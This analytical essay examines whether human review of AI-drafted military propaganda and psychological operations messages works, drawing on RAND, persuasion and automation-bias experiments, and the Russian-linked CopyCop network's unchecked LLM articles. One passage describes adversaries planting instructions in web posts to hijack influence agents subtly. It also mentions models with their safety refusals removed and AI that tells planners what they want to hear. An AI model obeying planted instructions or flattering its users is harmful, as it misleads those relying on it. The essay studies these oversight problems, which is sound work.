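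RAND says less about human review, and its summary proposes no point at which a person must approve a message. RAND lists hallucination (invented output) and security weaknesses new to evaluators among the technical risks. It also reports that users lack training and that "authorities are unclear", meaning that some users do not know who may approve what. It recommends that the Pentagon's information operations policy office develop guidelines for the output. So in July 2025, a month before Lessard gave his assurance, specialists who had studied the subject thought that the rules for using machine-written messages still had to be written.

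The researchers also found that the department has no standard criteria for assessing generative AI tools. If nobody measured how often a tool mistranslates or invents facts before buying it, the reviewer cannot know whether to expect one faulty draft in ten or one in a thousand. Units can make the problem worse by buying commercial tools out of their operating budgets, which RAND says has a shorter approval chain.

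### Ghost Machine and the missing linguist

The Army has already tried one message generator, Ghost Machine, in the field. It began as a voice-cloning program for training, and an Army psychological operations instructor demonstrated it in North Carolina in April 2024. Nextgov's *How Army special operators use deepfakes and drones* (2024) reports that one contractor designed it in about six weeks around commercially available models. It ran on a gaming laptop and, on good hardware, could copy a voice from a minute or less of recorded speech. In the demonstration, a fictional Chinese commander told his troops to surrender.

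The instructor, who gave only his first name, Achilles, is a native Spanish speaker and could say that the Spanish translation was good, but he could not say whether the Chinese was accurate. This doesn't matter much in a demonstration, but he was one of the people who knew the program best, and that knowledge did not help him judge the Chinese.

Captain Rachel Deppen's *The Invisible Front* describes a later, sturdier version that soldiers of the 7th Psychological Operations Battalion took to an exercise with the 82nd Airborne Division at Fort Polk, Louisiana. A soldier typed in a script, and within minutes the software produced a translated recording for a loudspeaker, in what sounded like a native speaker's voice. Deppen notes that the job used to require a linguist and recording equipment. She reports that the audio impressed a combat camera specialist who tested the system, but she gives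 no error count and doesn't mention anyone checking a translation.

The linguist who translated the script also reviewed it, even if nobody called him a reviewer. He could point out that a verb was wrong, that nobody from the province talks that way, or that a sentence was insulting. A team that uses Ghost Machine to save his time can lose this review without noticing.

Speech is also harder to check than text. An officer who does not know the language can look up the words in a leaflet one by one, but he cannot easily do that with a recording. He also will not notice if the speaker has the accent of the capital, which conscripts from the provinces may resent. A recording can sound fluent even when the translation is wrong. If its surrender instructions name the wrong bridge, soldiers who follow them may come under fire.

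Some checks are possible without a linguist on the spot. A different program could transcribe the recording and translate it back into English. This would probably reveal a missing "not" or a wrong place name, but two programs trained on similar text may make some of the same mistakes, and neither is likely to detect an irritating accent. The team could also send the recording to a linguist elsewhere, who might need five minutes to listen and reply. RAND's interviewees wanted small units to be able to write messages on a laptop with no internet connection and send them "instantly" once they had one. The team could first use that connection to send the recording to a linguist.

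For a surrender appeal, the best check may be to have linguists translate and record a few dozen sentences before the unit deploys, leaving gaps for the place and time. Such appeals do not vary much, so the team would lose little flexibility. It would need the generator only for a message that nobody foresaw. Without any of these precautions, the officer approves only the English script, not the translation the audience will hear.

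### Do rivals leave the US any choice?

Supporters of automation argue that the United States must match its opponents. William Marcellino, a behavioural scientist at RAND, told The Intercept that China and Russia are running large-scale AI-enabled influence campaigns and that countering them "likely requires AI at-scale responses". Two years earlier, Marcellino, Beauchamp-Mustafaga and colleagues (2023) wrote about Chinese "astroturfing", the manufacture of fake grassroots opinion, in *The Rise of Generative AI*.

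Major Austin Coombs, a psychological operations officer writing for the Modern War Institute, argues that software that drafts and distributes messages would be useful even if China did nothing, because it would let a small team serve more audiences. Several regional commands and embassies want the same few detachments, which have to split into smaller teams and cover large areas.

Coombs's point is the more persuasive of the two, since a team of four needs help with translation and with reading thousands of posts. Marcellino's argument supports automated detection for the same reason. It supports automated replies only if sending more messages changes more minds, and there is little evidence for that. The Central Command accounts never gained many followers. Emerson Brooking, a former Pentagon adviser now at the Atlantic Council, says that Russia has automated its influence operations and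 that the program is "not very good". OpenAI reported in May 2024 that Iranian, Chinese and Russian users of its tools had not had much success. Language models are much better now, so that last result deserves little weight, but even well-written messages need an audience that trusts their source. The 7th Battalion has begun to consider how to measure the effects of messages, and in the U.S. Army's *Modernizing Efforts* one of its sergeants, David Hargett, proposes a repeatable method for assessing how they affect behaviour.

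Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, rejects the idea that these systems only defend against similar systems used by others. She calls the offensive and defensive uses "two sides of the same coin" and says the technology would let the United States do the same things its adversaries do. SOCOM's wording partly supports her view, because software that suppresses dissenting arguments would work as well against honest critics as against Russian bots.

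Critics also doubt that the machines would do what their owners want. Brooking worries about invented facts and flattery. He expects that planners trying to win over a complex country they barely understand will lean on an AI that tells them "what they already want to hear". Simulated audiences could make this worse. Coombs favours them as a quick first test, though he accepts that they may not replace an experienced detachment. He explains that the software predicts reactions from audience characteristics that someone has entered. If planners enter their belief that the garrison's conscripts despise their commander, a leaflet calling him a coward will score well even if the belief is wrong. A reviewer from the same staff, who shares the belief, is unlikely to object.

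Khlaaf also worries that outsiders could take control of the agents. She says researchers have shown how easily they can "compromise and divert" such systems. An enemy can write a post containing instructions in the hope that an agent reading the open internet will obey them. If the agent then praised the enemy's commander, a human reviewer would notice at once. A cleverer opponent would have it spend its time answering unimportant posts, or be slightly rude to village elders. Approving messages one at a time, however carefully, is a poor defence against this, because each reply would pass inspection and the damage would show only to someone who read a few hundred of them together.

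The stakes of machine-written messages depend on the audience. Andrew Lohn, formerly of the National Security Council, told The Intercept that he would not worry much if AI fooled some foreign soldiers about the day of a raid and whether it would come by boat or helicopter. A mistake in such a message would affect few people and matter for only a few days. A commander could reasonably accept a quick review of these messages and insist on a slow one for anything addressed to civilians. SOCOM's request for models of entire societies suggests it has the larger audience in mind.

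## Experiments in which people select and edit machine-written text

An officer who reviews a machine's draft before it goes out can polish it by choosing the most effective version and improving its wording. The officer can also check it by comparing its claims with evidence and stopping it if they are wrong. A quick review may be enough for polishing, because any fluent reader can see that one leaflet is duller than another. But nobody can tell from a leaflet alone whether, for example, an enemy relief column really turned back. Researchers have measured polishing on actual propaganda, but they have measured checking mostly on puzzles and quiz questions with undisputed answers.

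### Choosing the most persuasive article

In *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (2024), Goldstein, Chao and colleagues compared machine-written articles with propaganda from real covert campaigns. They took six articles that journalists or researchers had linked to Iran or Russia, one of which claimed that Saudi Arabia had committed to help fund the wall on the US–Mexico border. They then had GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, write three articles on each topic. In December 2021 they surveyed 8,221 American adults. As a baseline, each respondent first rated the main claims of four of the original articles without reading anything about them. The respondent then read one article on each of the other two topics and rated the main claims for those topics.

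The researchers also simulated several kinds of human help. In one version, a person read all 18 GPT-3 articles and removed any that did not make the intended claim. In another, they improved the English in the model's instructions. The last version used the improved instructions and only the best of the three articles on each topic.

| What respondents read | Share who agreed with the claim |
|---|---|
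| Nothing on the topic | 24.4% |
| Original propaganda | 47.4% |
| GPT-3 articles, unselected | 43.5% |
| GPT-3 articles, off-message ones removed | 45.6% |
| GPT-3 articles, edited instructions | 46.4% |
| GPT-3 articles, edited instructions and best of three | 52.7% |

Without any human selection, the machine-written articles raised agreement by 19 points. A person then removed the off-message articles, only two of the 18, which added about two points. After that, the gap between the machine-written articles and the originals was no longer statistically significant, though this does not prove that they were equally persuasive.

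The 52.7% figure needs more caution because the researchers identified the best article on each topic by how many respondents it had persuaded, which no officer knows before publishing. He would have to guess or pay for a survey first. Some of the best articles probably also scored well partly because of who happened to read them, so their scores would likely fall in a second survey. Choosing the best of three also means discarding two thirds of the output, which may not appeal to an organisation that wants volume, such as the state-backed site in *Generative propaganda* that used AI to publish more articles on more subjects.

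Today's models write far better than GPT-3, so a human editor may have less to add. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) cites newer experiments in which language models changed political opinions as effectively as professional consultants and expert debaters. Persuading survey respondents is easier than running a successful campaign, however. Micah Hanks, in The Debrief, quotes Goldstein's warning against assuming that a campaign is effective just because it uses AI.

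The person who selected the articles judged whether each one made its point and did not have to judge whether the point was true. Goldstein and colleagues describe several of the six claims as false or debatable, so a fact-checker would have rejected articles that this selector kept. This criterion was reasonable for a study of persuasion, but it means the experiment does not measure how often a reviewer catches errors.

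Selecting for persuasiveness can even make accuracy worse. Suppose the software writes three leaflets for the garrison, and one includes an invented claim that the commander has already sent his family to safety. The unit tests all three on prisoners from the same province, who like that leaflet best because of the invented claim. The test can reveal an insulting verb, but not a falsehood that the prisoners find convincing.

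People do better when asked directly whether a text is true. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* describes an experiment by Spitale and colleagues in which 697 people judged whether tweets were true or false. Their average score on false tweets was 0.92 when a person had written them and 0.89 when GPT-3 had. GPT-3's falsehoods were slightly harder to spot, but readers who knew to look for falsehoods still recognized most of them. A reviewer ordered to judge whether a series will achieve its objective is answering a different question.

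### A Canadian test of recruitment messages

The closest available test of military messaging is *I need this yesterday* (2024), in which Devereaux and Lteif used three commercial AI tools to prepare material for a recruitment campaign. Both worked for Defence Research and Development Canada, the defence department's research agency, and Lteif was in its public affairs office. They produced two briefing notes, a blog post, a Facebook advertisement, a tweet and a publication calendar in 45 minutes.

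The researchers call this a "controlled experiment", but it had no control group. They wrote the instructions and judged the results themselves, knowing that a machine had produced everything, and did not show the products to any potential recruits. The only direct comparison was between the two briefing notes. They preferred the first, partly because they had given the software more detailed instructions for it. They report that the tools took a fraction of the usual time, but they did not time anyone doing the same work by hand. The 45 minutes covers only the production of drafts, which would still need review before publication.

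Devereaux and Lteif conclude that the tools produce solid first drafts that a knowledgeable person must supervise. Three of their examples show what such a person can catch. A tweet promised a signing bonus of up to $19,000, although the bonus depends on the job and many recruits would not get one. A blog post used the American spelling "defense". When they asked for pictures of helicopters, the software added that one model would cost more than $14.87 billion over its lifetime and that deliveries were late.

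Only the bonus was a factual problem. The spelling was a matter of house style. The helicopter's stated cost was correct, as far as anyone knew, but the authors wanted it left out because it would not attract recruits. Deleting an awkward fact and correcting a misleading claim each count as one edit, but only the correction makes the message more accurate.

Devereaux and Lteif caught the error about the bonus because they knew how bonuses work, but they do not mention several other faults in the drafts they print. The preferred briefing note presents a "streamlined pool" of recruits as a problem, when it clearly means a shrunken one. The software translated "streamlined" into French as "restreint", meaning restricted, so a commander who read only the French would not know that the English was wrong. The translation also has a heading that promotes "Programmes d'Incentive", although "incentive"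 is not the French word and a second AI assistant had already corrected the grammar. Devereaux and Lteif nevertheless call translation the "low-hanging fruit" of military AI, and their list of errors includes none from the translation.

They also asked the software to write a conclusion for an article about AI in military public affairs. The conclusion it produced was about AI in recruitment, and included a claim that AI would minimize human bias, which the test had not examined. They printed it as a sample without noting the change of subject. They may have noticed all these faults and thought them too minor to mention. Nobody planted or counted errors, so the test cannot show what share the two reviewers missed.

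Ordinary proofreading also missed errors in their own paper. The abstract spells the agency's name "Defense", the same mistake they found in the blog post. The results section includes a sentence left over from a document template: "This is an example of a paragraph that follows the section title." The defence department approved the paper for public release with these errors in it. They do no harm, and there is no sign that a machine wrote them.

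Public affairs is also an easier case than MISO. Devereaux and Lteif were openly addressing fellow citizens about an employer they knew well, so they could judge a claim about bonuses from experience. A psychological operations officer addresses foreigners whose language he may not read, and he has no such experience to help him judge a claim about a garrison's rations.

The fictional case that inspired the test, taken from an ethics course, illustrates a further danger. A Major Hinton, who knows little about recruitment, has an AI system draft a briefing note. She spends an hour reviewing and formatting it, makes minor changes and sends it on without explaining how the AI was used. Her commander, amazed at her speed, passes it up the chain, and it later influences the unit's recruitment strategy. Everyone above her assumes the note is the opinion of an officer who has studied the matter.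 A surrender leaflet that passes through several headquarters could gain authority in the same way, because each office might assume that an earlier one had checked it.

### Cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use "cognitive surrender" to mean adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny, so that it replaces one's own reasoning. They distinguish this from cognitive offloading, in which a person hands part of a task to a tool but keeps thinking, as when an accountant uses a calculator. The paper, a preprint from the Wharton School, reports three experiments with a total of 1,372 participants.

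In the first experiment, 359 people solved seven puzzles, each with an obvious answer that is wrong. In a classic puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. A third of the participants worked alone. The others could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly set up to give the right answer to some puzzles and the obvious wrong one to others.

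People with access to a chatbot consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. They followed the advice they received 92.7% of the time when it was right and 79.8% when it was wrong. People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles, while those with access to the chatbot solved 71.0% when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong.

The 79.8% figure overstates how gullible people were. More than half of the answers from people working alone were also wrong, and many of those people presumably fell for the same obvious answer that the chatbot gave. Someone who already thinks the ball costs ten cents does not surrender their judgment by agreeing with a chatbot that says so. The fall in correct answers, from 45.8% to 31.5%, is a better measure of the harm. Shaw and Nave report a large effect, with a Cohen's *h* of 0.81 (this measures the distance between two percentages, and 0.2 counts as small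 and 0.8 as large). But that figure compares right advice with wrong advice, so it includes the benefit of the right advice. Compared with working alone, the harm from wrong advice is about 0.3.

The participants did not notice the harm done by the chatbot's wrong answers. About half of its answers were wrong, yet participants who used it rated their confidence at 77.0% on average, against 65.3% for people working alone. Receiving more wrong answers did not significantly reduce their confidence. A reviewer may therefore feel sure of a draft because a machine wrote it.

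In the second experiment, some of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds for each puzzle. They followed 72.3% of the wrong advice they asked for, about the same as the 74.6% among participants without a time limit. But they were worse at solving puzzles without the chatbot, getting 32.6% right, compared with 46.9% for those without a limit.

In the third experiment, some of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a chance at a $20 prize for each correct answer, and they learned at once whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the wrong advice, compared with 20.0% among the others. They also followed slightly more of the right advice, so they had become better at telling right advice from wrong, not just more suspicious. Even so, they solved only 45.5% of the puzzles when the chatbot was wrong, compared with 64.2% when they had no chatbot. Because the same people received both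 the money and the feedback, the experiment cannot separate their effects. Officers have stronger reasons to be careful than these participants did, but they seldom learn which of their approvals were mistakes.

Across all three experiments, people who consulted a chatbot that was wrong followed it in 73.2% of cases. In 19.7% they rejected its answer and found the right one, and in 7.1% they rejected it and gave another wrong answer. Shaw and Nave count these last cases as failures. In message review they would be successes, because a reviewer can stop a bad leaflet without being able to write a good one. Counted that way, people stopped about 27% of the wrong answers. Officers should not be expected to have the same catch rate, because the puzzles are designed to mislead and no armed force would keep using software that was wrong half the time.

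### Reviewers who never see the answer

Jones and colleagues had participants answer 30 questions, mostly in physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and then discuss five of them with an adviser for up to five minutes each before answering again. In one group the adviser was a language model that always argued for the right answer, and in another it was a language model that always argued for the wrong one.

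When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the model that was always right persuaded them 67% of the time and the one that was always wrong 21%. Without that feedback, the rates were 38% for the model that was always right and 48% for the one that was always wrong, and the researchers treat the two as equally persuasive. Participants could not tell from the conversations alone that a model was always wrong.

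The questions were hard. In a preliminary test, students choosing between two options got 47% right, which is no better than chance. People who know so little about a subject have little basis for disputing a confident argument. The result therefore applies less to a specialist reading about his own field, but it applies fairly well to an officer approving a leaflet in a language he cannot read.

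People also relied heavily on the model in their first conversations, before they had evidence that it was reliable, and relied on it less only when they saw evidence of mistakes. In the fourth experiment, they followed language models 83% of the time and human advisers 65% of the time. Conversations with a model also persuaded people more than its answer alone did. So an officer who doubts a claim and asks the software to justify it may become more convinced without seeing any new evidence.

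Participants in these experiments had to give an answer, whereas a reviewer can withhold approval of a draft until he knows more. It therefore matters whether people still admit ignorance when a machine offers them an answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) tested this with questions that its language model almost always got wrong. Participants who saw the advice were less willing to say that they did not know, even though they could earn money for accuracy. An officer without a linguist ought to say that he cannot tell whether a translation is right. If a fluent draft makes him less likely to say so, it weakens his best safeguard.

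### Opinions that change during writing

All these experiments concern questions of fact. A reviewer also has to make value judgments, such as whether to frighten conscripts by mentioning their families. On those questions, the machine may influence the opinions the reviewer uses to judge its work.

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an assistant that suggested text as they typed, which the researchers had set to favour one side. Another 500 people judged the opinions in the finished texts. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) reports that writers with a biased assistant were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with it. They were also more likely to hold that opinion in a survey afterwards.

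*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci and colleagues, 2026) found the same in two experiments with 2,582 people. The topics included the death penalty, standardized testing and whether felons should vote. Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* puts the shift at about half a point on a five-point scale. Most participants thought the suggestions were reasonable and did not notice the bias or the change in their own views. Warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not prevent the shift.

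Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that the suggestions changed opinions more than ready-made arguments did. The researchers attribute this to people in effect writing the opinion themselves when they accept a suggestion, which can change what they believe. This is probably only part of the explanation, because Particle.news reports that opinions also shifted among people who did not accept the suggested text.

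Half a point is a moderate change, and it may fade, since the surveys came straight after the writing. The researchers also chose the bias deliberately, whereas a military system might have no consistent bias or an unintended one. If it regularly suggests harsher wording because harsher leaflets scored well with simulated audiences, an officer who spends a morning revising drafts with it may find threats to families more acceptable afterwards. Catch rates would not measure this change, because he would not have missed an error, but the commander who relies on him for an independent opinion would get one that the software had helped to form.

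Heavy editing is therefore not necessarily proof of careful review. An officer who rewrites half of a leaflet with the software's help does more work than one who reads it once and makes notes in the margin, but he may be less able to judge it impartially. A unit could easily have one person revise the draft and another, who has not used the software, decide whether to send it, but none of these experiments tested that arrangement.

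### Doctors who edit machine drafts

Professionals don't always accept a machine's output. Hospitals have tried using language models to draft replies to patients' messages. A clinician reads each draft and can send, edit or discard it. This is closer to reviewing a military message than solving a puzzle is, because a professional is responsible for a fluent text addressed to a particular reader.

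*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found 35 studies, published between 2023 and 2025, of machine-written draft replies to patients. In trials with real patients, clinicians used few of the drafts and almost always had to edit the ones they did use. The drafts were usually longer than the clinicians' own replies and did not reliably save time, though many clinicians felt their workload was lighter.

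It is harder to say how many errors they caught, because researchers often measured how much a clinician changed a draft, which counts a warmer greeting the same way as a corrected dose. Style and accuracy also vary separately, so a clear and kind reply may not be correct. In a small study described in *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses*, health workers rated ten replies by GPT-3.5 as more readable and more empathetic than ten by doctors, but found no significant difference in accuracy.

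Experience only partly protects people from accepting wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. The suggestions were categories, not prose. According to the review, fluent language plausibly makes people even more likely to accept a wrong answer, but it found no study that had tested this directly.

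Clinicians replying to patients have an advantage over radiologists facing a difficult image, because they often know the patient, can open the medical record, and can write a short reply themselves if the machine's draft looks doubtful. An officer can discard a draft leaflet as freely only if he could write the leaflet himself.

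## State-backed campaigns that published machine text with little checking

Since 2023, the operators of CopyCop, a Russian-linked network of fake news sites, have used language models to rewrite other outlets' news with a pro-Russian slant. They publish under invented names, so they don't have to answer to readers for what the model writes. Many of the published articles still contain the operators' instructions or the model's remarks. Outsiders have no review records for a campaign like this, so these slips are the best evidence of how much checking took place.

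The network grew out of DCWeekly, a site that posed as an American news outlet. Researchers link both to John Mark Dougan, a former Florida deputy sheriff who fled to Moscow in 2016. Some call the wider operation Storm-1516.

### Instructions left in the text

In September 2023, on the first day it used a language model, DCWeekly published an article with a notice that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated the text and that the article's opinions were not necessarily those of Fox News. The notice showed readers which tool the site used and whose story it had copied.

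*Russia-Linked CopyCop Uses LLMs to Weaponize Influence Content at Scale* (2024), a report by the threat-tracking company Recorded Future, describes a more persistent mistake. More than 90 articles on one site contained the same instruction to rewrite the text "taking a conservative stance against the liberal policies of the Macron administration". The site had copied all of these articles from two French outlets, La Croix and TV5Monde. A script that pasted the instruction into every article from those outlets would explain the repetition, so the copies probably came from a single error. Still, anyone who read the site regularly would have noticed, and a search for the sentence would have found every copy in seconds.

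TNW's *LLMs have become a weapon of information warfare* (2024) quotes a remark that is more embarrassing for the operators. After translating an article, the model added, "I have omitted the requested cynical tone and biased context from the translation." The site published the article with the remark attached and without the slant that was the reason for rewriting it. A reviewer who checked only whether the article served the campaign's objective would have stopped it.

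The most detailed leak was in a French article about Jeffrey Epstein. Icard, Vuichard and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Propaganda Forensics*, for which they collected 2,646 French articles that 84 of the network's sites published between December 2024 and December 2025. The article included a ten-point checklist of how the model had followed the operators' instructions, which included condemning President Macron and the Ukrainian leadership and writing favourably about Putin. Another instruction was not to mention other media, but the checklist included the names of the outlets that the model had removed, so the published article revealed the sources that the operators wanted to hide.

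These leftover notes don't quite prove that nobody read the articles. The notes often come at the end, so an editor may have read only the opening paragraphs. Someone may have checked an early draft before a script produced the final version, or an editor may have seen the note and not cared. But in every case the campaign lacked a working final check, because anyone who had to approve the article, read it to the end and cared about the result would have deleted the note.

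### DCWeekly before and after the language model

In *Generative propaganda* (PNAS Nexus, 2025), Morgan Wack and colleagues used one of these slips to date a change in how DCWeekly wrote its articles, which gave them a natural experiment. They examined 22,889 articles the site posted between April and November 2023. Before 20 September, the site copied stories almost word for word, mostly from The Gateway Pundit, an American site, and the Russian state broadcaster RT. From that date, its wording was new, but the facts, quotations and pictures still matched stories that other outlets had published the same day.

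Daily output rose to 2.4 times its level in the site's earlier, busier months. The researchers chose those months because output had fallen sharply in the two months before the change, and using that period would have exaggerated the increase. They could not rule out that the operators had also changed something else, such as the number of staff.

The range of subjects seems to have widened too. The site began to draw on Fox News and on Russian state media translated by the model, whereas the old method had limited it to outlets that already had the desired slant. Between June and October, scores from a text classifier, on a scale of 0 to 1, rose from 0.29 to 0.69 for mentions of guns and from 0.61 to 0.83 for crime. The increases remained after the researchers allowed for coverage of the wars in Ukraine and Israel. They also report that entropy, a measure of topic diversity, "almost" doubled,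 though their figures, 0.29 and 0.45, show a rise of about 55%. They calculated entropy for each article and then averaged the results, so it measures how many topics a typical article mixes. A site that covered many subjects in separate articles could still score low. The new sources and the classifier scores are therefore better evidence that the site covered more subjects.

The researchers tested persuasiveness on 880 American adults, using ten randomly chosen articles about the war in Ukraine from each period. Articles from both periods raised agreement with their main claims, much as machine-written propaganda had done in the laboratory. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant. Readers found the site equally credible in both periods, even though its output had more than doubled.

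This is good evidence about DCWeekly's ordinary articles but weak evidence about the few that contained leftover notes. A random sample of ten probably included none of those, so nobody knows how the respondents would have reacted to one.

DCWeekly also used the model to choose stories, and some articles still contained its score and explanation. The model gave 75 to a Fox News story about alleged abuses at the US tax authority because it was "of significant importance". It also gave 75 to a story about a threat to police officers, although its explanation included the caveat that the story might not have global implications. Wack and colleagues could not tell whether a person looked at these scores or a script published whatever scored high enough. If it was a script, a person may have contributed nothing to a given article except instructions written months earlier.

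### The link to Russian military intelligence

CopyCop is more relevant to a study of military campaigns if an armed force was behind it. At first, in May 2024, Recorded Future considered it very likely that the network operated from Russia, but called Russian government support or oversight only a "realistic possibility".

The main evidence came that October, in a Washington Post investigation that the Sun Journal republished. A European intelligence service had shown the Post more than 150 documents. According to these, an officer of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, had been paying Dougan since April 2022. Some of the money came after his sites had trouble using Western AI systems in spring 2024, and he acquired a server to run his own. According to the documents, the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, a Moscow institute, also subsidized and directed him. Dougan denied knowing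 the officer or taking money from anyone, and said the documents must be fabricated. The head of the institute called the claims absurd.

At the end of 2024 the US government imposed sanctions on the institute. The U.S. Treasury's announcement, *Treasury Sanctions Entities in Iran and Russia That Attempted to Interfere*, states that the GRU directed and funded the institute's work with generative AI, including the server, part of the rent for the apartment that housed it, and at least 100 websites. The announcement does not name Dougan or CopyCop, and the Treasury published no underlying evidence.

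By September 2025 Recorded Future had become more confident. Its *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) calls it very likely that Dougan runs the sites with support from the institute and the GRU. However, it relies on the Washington Post and the Treasury for the GRU's role, so it should not count as a third independent finding on that point. The Council of the EU, which sanctioned Dougan in December 2025, used the cautious phrase "publicly accused" to describe his role in CopyCop.

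GRU funding is therefore probable, but the public case rests on a government's claims and on documents that outsiders cannot inspect. It is less certain how closely the GRU supervised the articles. In the one instruction that the Washington Post describes in detail, the officer wanted Dougan and other reporters to publish, "within one hour", a claim that Russian troops had killed foreign mercenaries, and promised bonuses to everyone if they did. The newspaper's account does not mention anyone checking a text before release. CopyCop is thus evidence of what happens when a campaign has little or no approval process, rather than of trained reviewers failing at their job.

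### How many articles went unread?

In the French collection, Icard and colleagues flagged 238 articles, or about 9%, and found at least one slip on 50 of the 84 sites. They describe their figures as approximate because they used another language model to find the slips and did not compare its results with a human count. The 9% is therefore not a reliable minimum for the share of articles that nobody checked.

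Some of the flagged articles are also weak evidence of a failure to check. Of these, 81, most on one site, contain a claim to some special identity, typically that of an expert with more than 30 years of experience. A careless editor might have left that in deliberately, since false credentials suit a fake newspaper. Another 42 contain stray English, including "Subscribe to get the latest posts sent to your email", which could just as easily have come from the website's software. The remaining 115, about 4% of the collection, contain the model's remarks about its task, which are hard to explain except as a failure to check.

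Even an exact count of published slips would not give the share of articles that someone had reviewed, because the count depends on both how often the model makes slips and how often an editor removes them. If 9% of published articles contain a note from the model, the model may have left notes in 9% of its drafts and nobody removed any. It may also have left them in 18% and an editor removed half, or in 90% and an editor removed nine out of ten.

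A researcher could narrow this down by running the leaked instructions through the same model on the same source articles and counting the notes in the raw drafts. If the drafts contained notes far more often than the published articles did, somebody or some program was removing them. But it is hard to know which model to use. Recorded Future believes that CopyCop runs versions of Meta's Llama 3 with the safety refusals removed. Icard and colleagues tested this by having seven models rewrite the articles, on the theory that a model changes machine-written text less than human writing. The Llama models behaved as predicted, but so did two from the Mistral family, which nobody had suspected.

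The experiment would also measure only whether editors removed obvious leftover chatbot text. An editor may delete "Please note that this rewrite" without checking whether the article is true, and the cleaned article may still be full of invented facts that no outsider has traced to the model.

The known campaigns are not a fair sample, because researchers are more likely to find careless campaigns than careful ones. NBC News (2025), in *Large online propaganda campaigns are flooding the internet with 'AI slop'*, reported that the analytics company Graphika had studied nine state-linked or otherwise established campaigns that use AI and found that they often used it badly. If a government reviews its covert machine-written articles very well, they look like everyone else's and may not appear in any study.

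### Errors too cheap to prevent

Perhaps the operators knew about the mistakes and decided that preventing them was not worth the trouble. Checking would have taken little work. Recorded Future counted more than 19,000 articles on the network by March 2024, not including DCWeekly's. At half a minute per article, one person could have checked the end of each for leftover notes in about four working weeks. Using a program to search for phrases such as "language model" would have taken almost no effort. The 90 copies of the Macron instruction show that nobody was running even that search on the site where they appeared.

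The purpose of the articles helps explain this neglect. Wack and colleagues think that most of DCWeekly's content was there to make the site look like a newspaper when it published an invented story, such as the claim that President Zelensky had bought luxury yachts. People put their effort into the invented stories. Recorded Future describes a smaller set of targeted articles written by hand among the machine text, and its *Russia-Linked CopyCop Expands to Cover US Elections, Target Political Leaders* (2024) notes that the machine-written content drew little attention on social media. Of 35 American sites that the company identified in 2025, only six had carried an original story or been mentioned on social media, and mistakes on the other 29 could embarrass the operators only if someone went looking for them.

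Exposure did not stop the operators either. Researchers at Clemson University connected DCWeekly to Dougan's other sites through its network address, so cleaner text would not have kept the network hidden. The operators lost some domains and some access to Western AI systems, then set up at least 300 new sites in 2025. NewsGuard, a company that tracks disinformation, put the network's cumulative views at 37.7 million in May 2024 and 64 million by October. This rapid growth came after the network had become notorious.

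Dougan also seems to have known that his models had faults. At a public discussion in Moscow in January 2025, he complained that there was no very good model for promoting Russian news. Switching to models that don't refuse requests probably made the errors worse, because the methods that remove refusals can also make a model less reliable at following instructions, according to Recorded Future. He may have accepted clumsier text in return for a system that no American company could switch off. If he expected errors and considered them harmless, he was not showing automation bias.

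Other evidence points to carelessness. The article that lacked its intended cynical tone was a failure by the operators' own standards, even if it did them little harm. In June 2025 a CopyCop site called Silver City News published an "exclusive" about a supposed Russian plan for a massive attack on Ukraine, which other pro-Russian networks then spread. Although this was a targeted story rather than backdrop, it ended with a note that "this rewrite aims to provide a clear and concise summary". According to the Washington Post's documents, Dougan had told the head of the Moscow institute that the quality of his machine-written articles was "superlative". He may not have believed this, since he was speaking to a source of his funding, but if he did, he trusted the model too much.

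The operators probably made a crude decision to publish without checking and then stopped paying attention, even where a mistake could hurt them. That decision would make much less sense for the surrender leaflet, where a mistake could get a conscript killed. An armed force that copied CopyCop's habits to publish more would face consequences that CopyCop never faced.

### What is known of Chinese campaigns

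For China, the evidence is more often about plans than about published text. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (August 2025) appeared after researchers at Vanderbilt University had drawn attention to internal documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese company that works on AI-driven influence. Such documents can show what a company has built or hopes to sell, but a firm seeking government contracts has reason to overstate what its product can do. They are also weak evidence of human review, because even a written rule that staff approve every message would not show that staff read the messages. Without a collection of posts traced to the company, researchers cannot look for slips as they did with CopyCop.

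Chinese military writing on automated influence is further removed from practice. Marcellino and colleagues, in their 2023 work on astroturfing, discussed the military's interest in using generative AI to make fake accounts more convincing. Like SOCOM's wish list, articles by military researchers show what their writers find attractive. A writer who doesn't mention human approval may have rejected it or may have been writing about something else.

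Evidence of Chinese practice comes mainly from OpenAI, which can see what its users ask for. In an operation that the company described in 2025 and named "Sneer Review", Chinese operatives had ChatGPT write comments attacking a Taiwanese game in which players try to defeat the Chinese Communist Party. The Diplomat's *For Beijing's Foreign Disinformation, the Era of AI-Driven Operations Has Arrived* (2025) reports that they then had it write a long article claiming that the game had met with widespread backlash. People chose the target and the story, but the model wrote both the comments and the article, so an editor who checked the article against the comments would have found its claim well supported.

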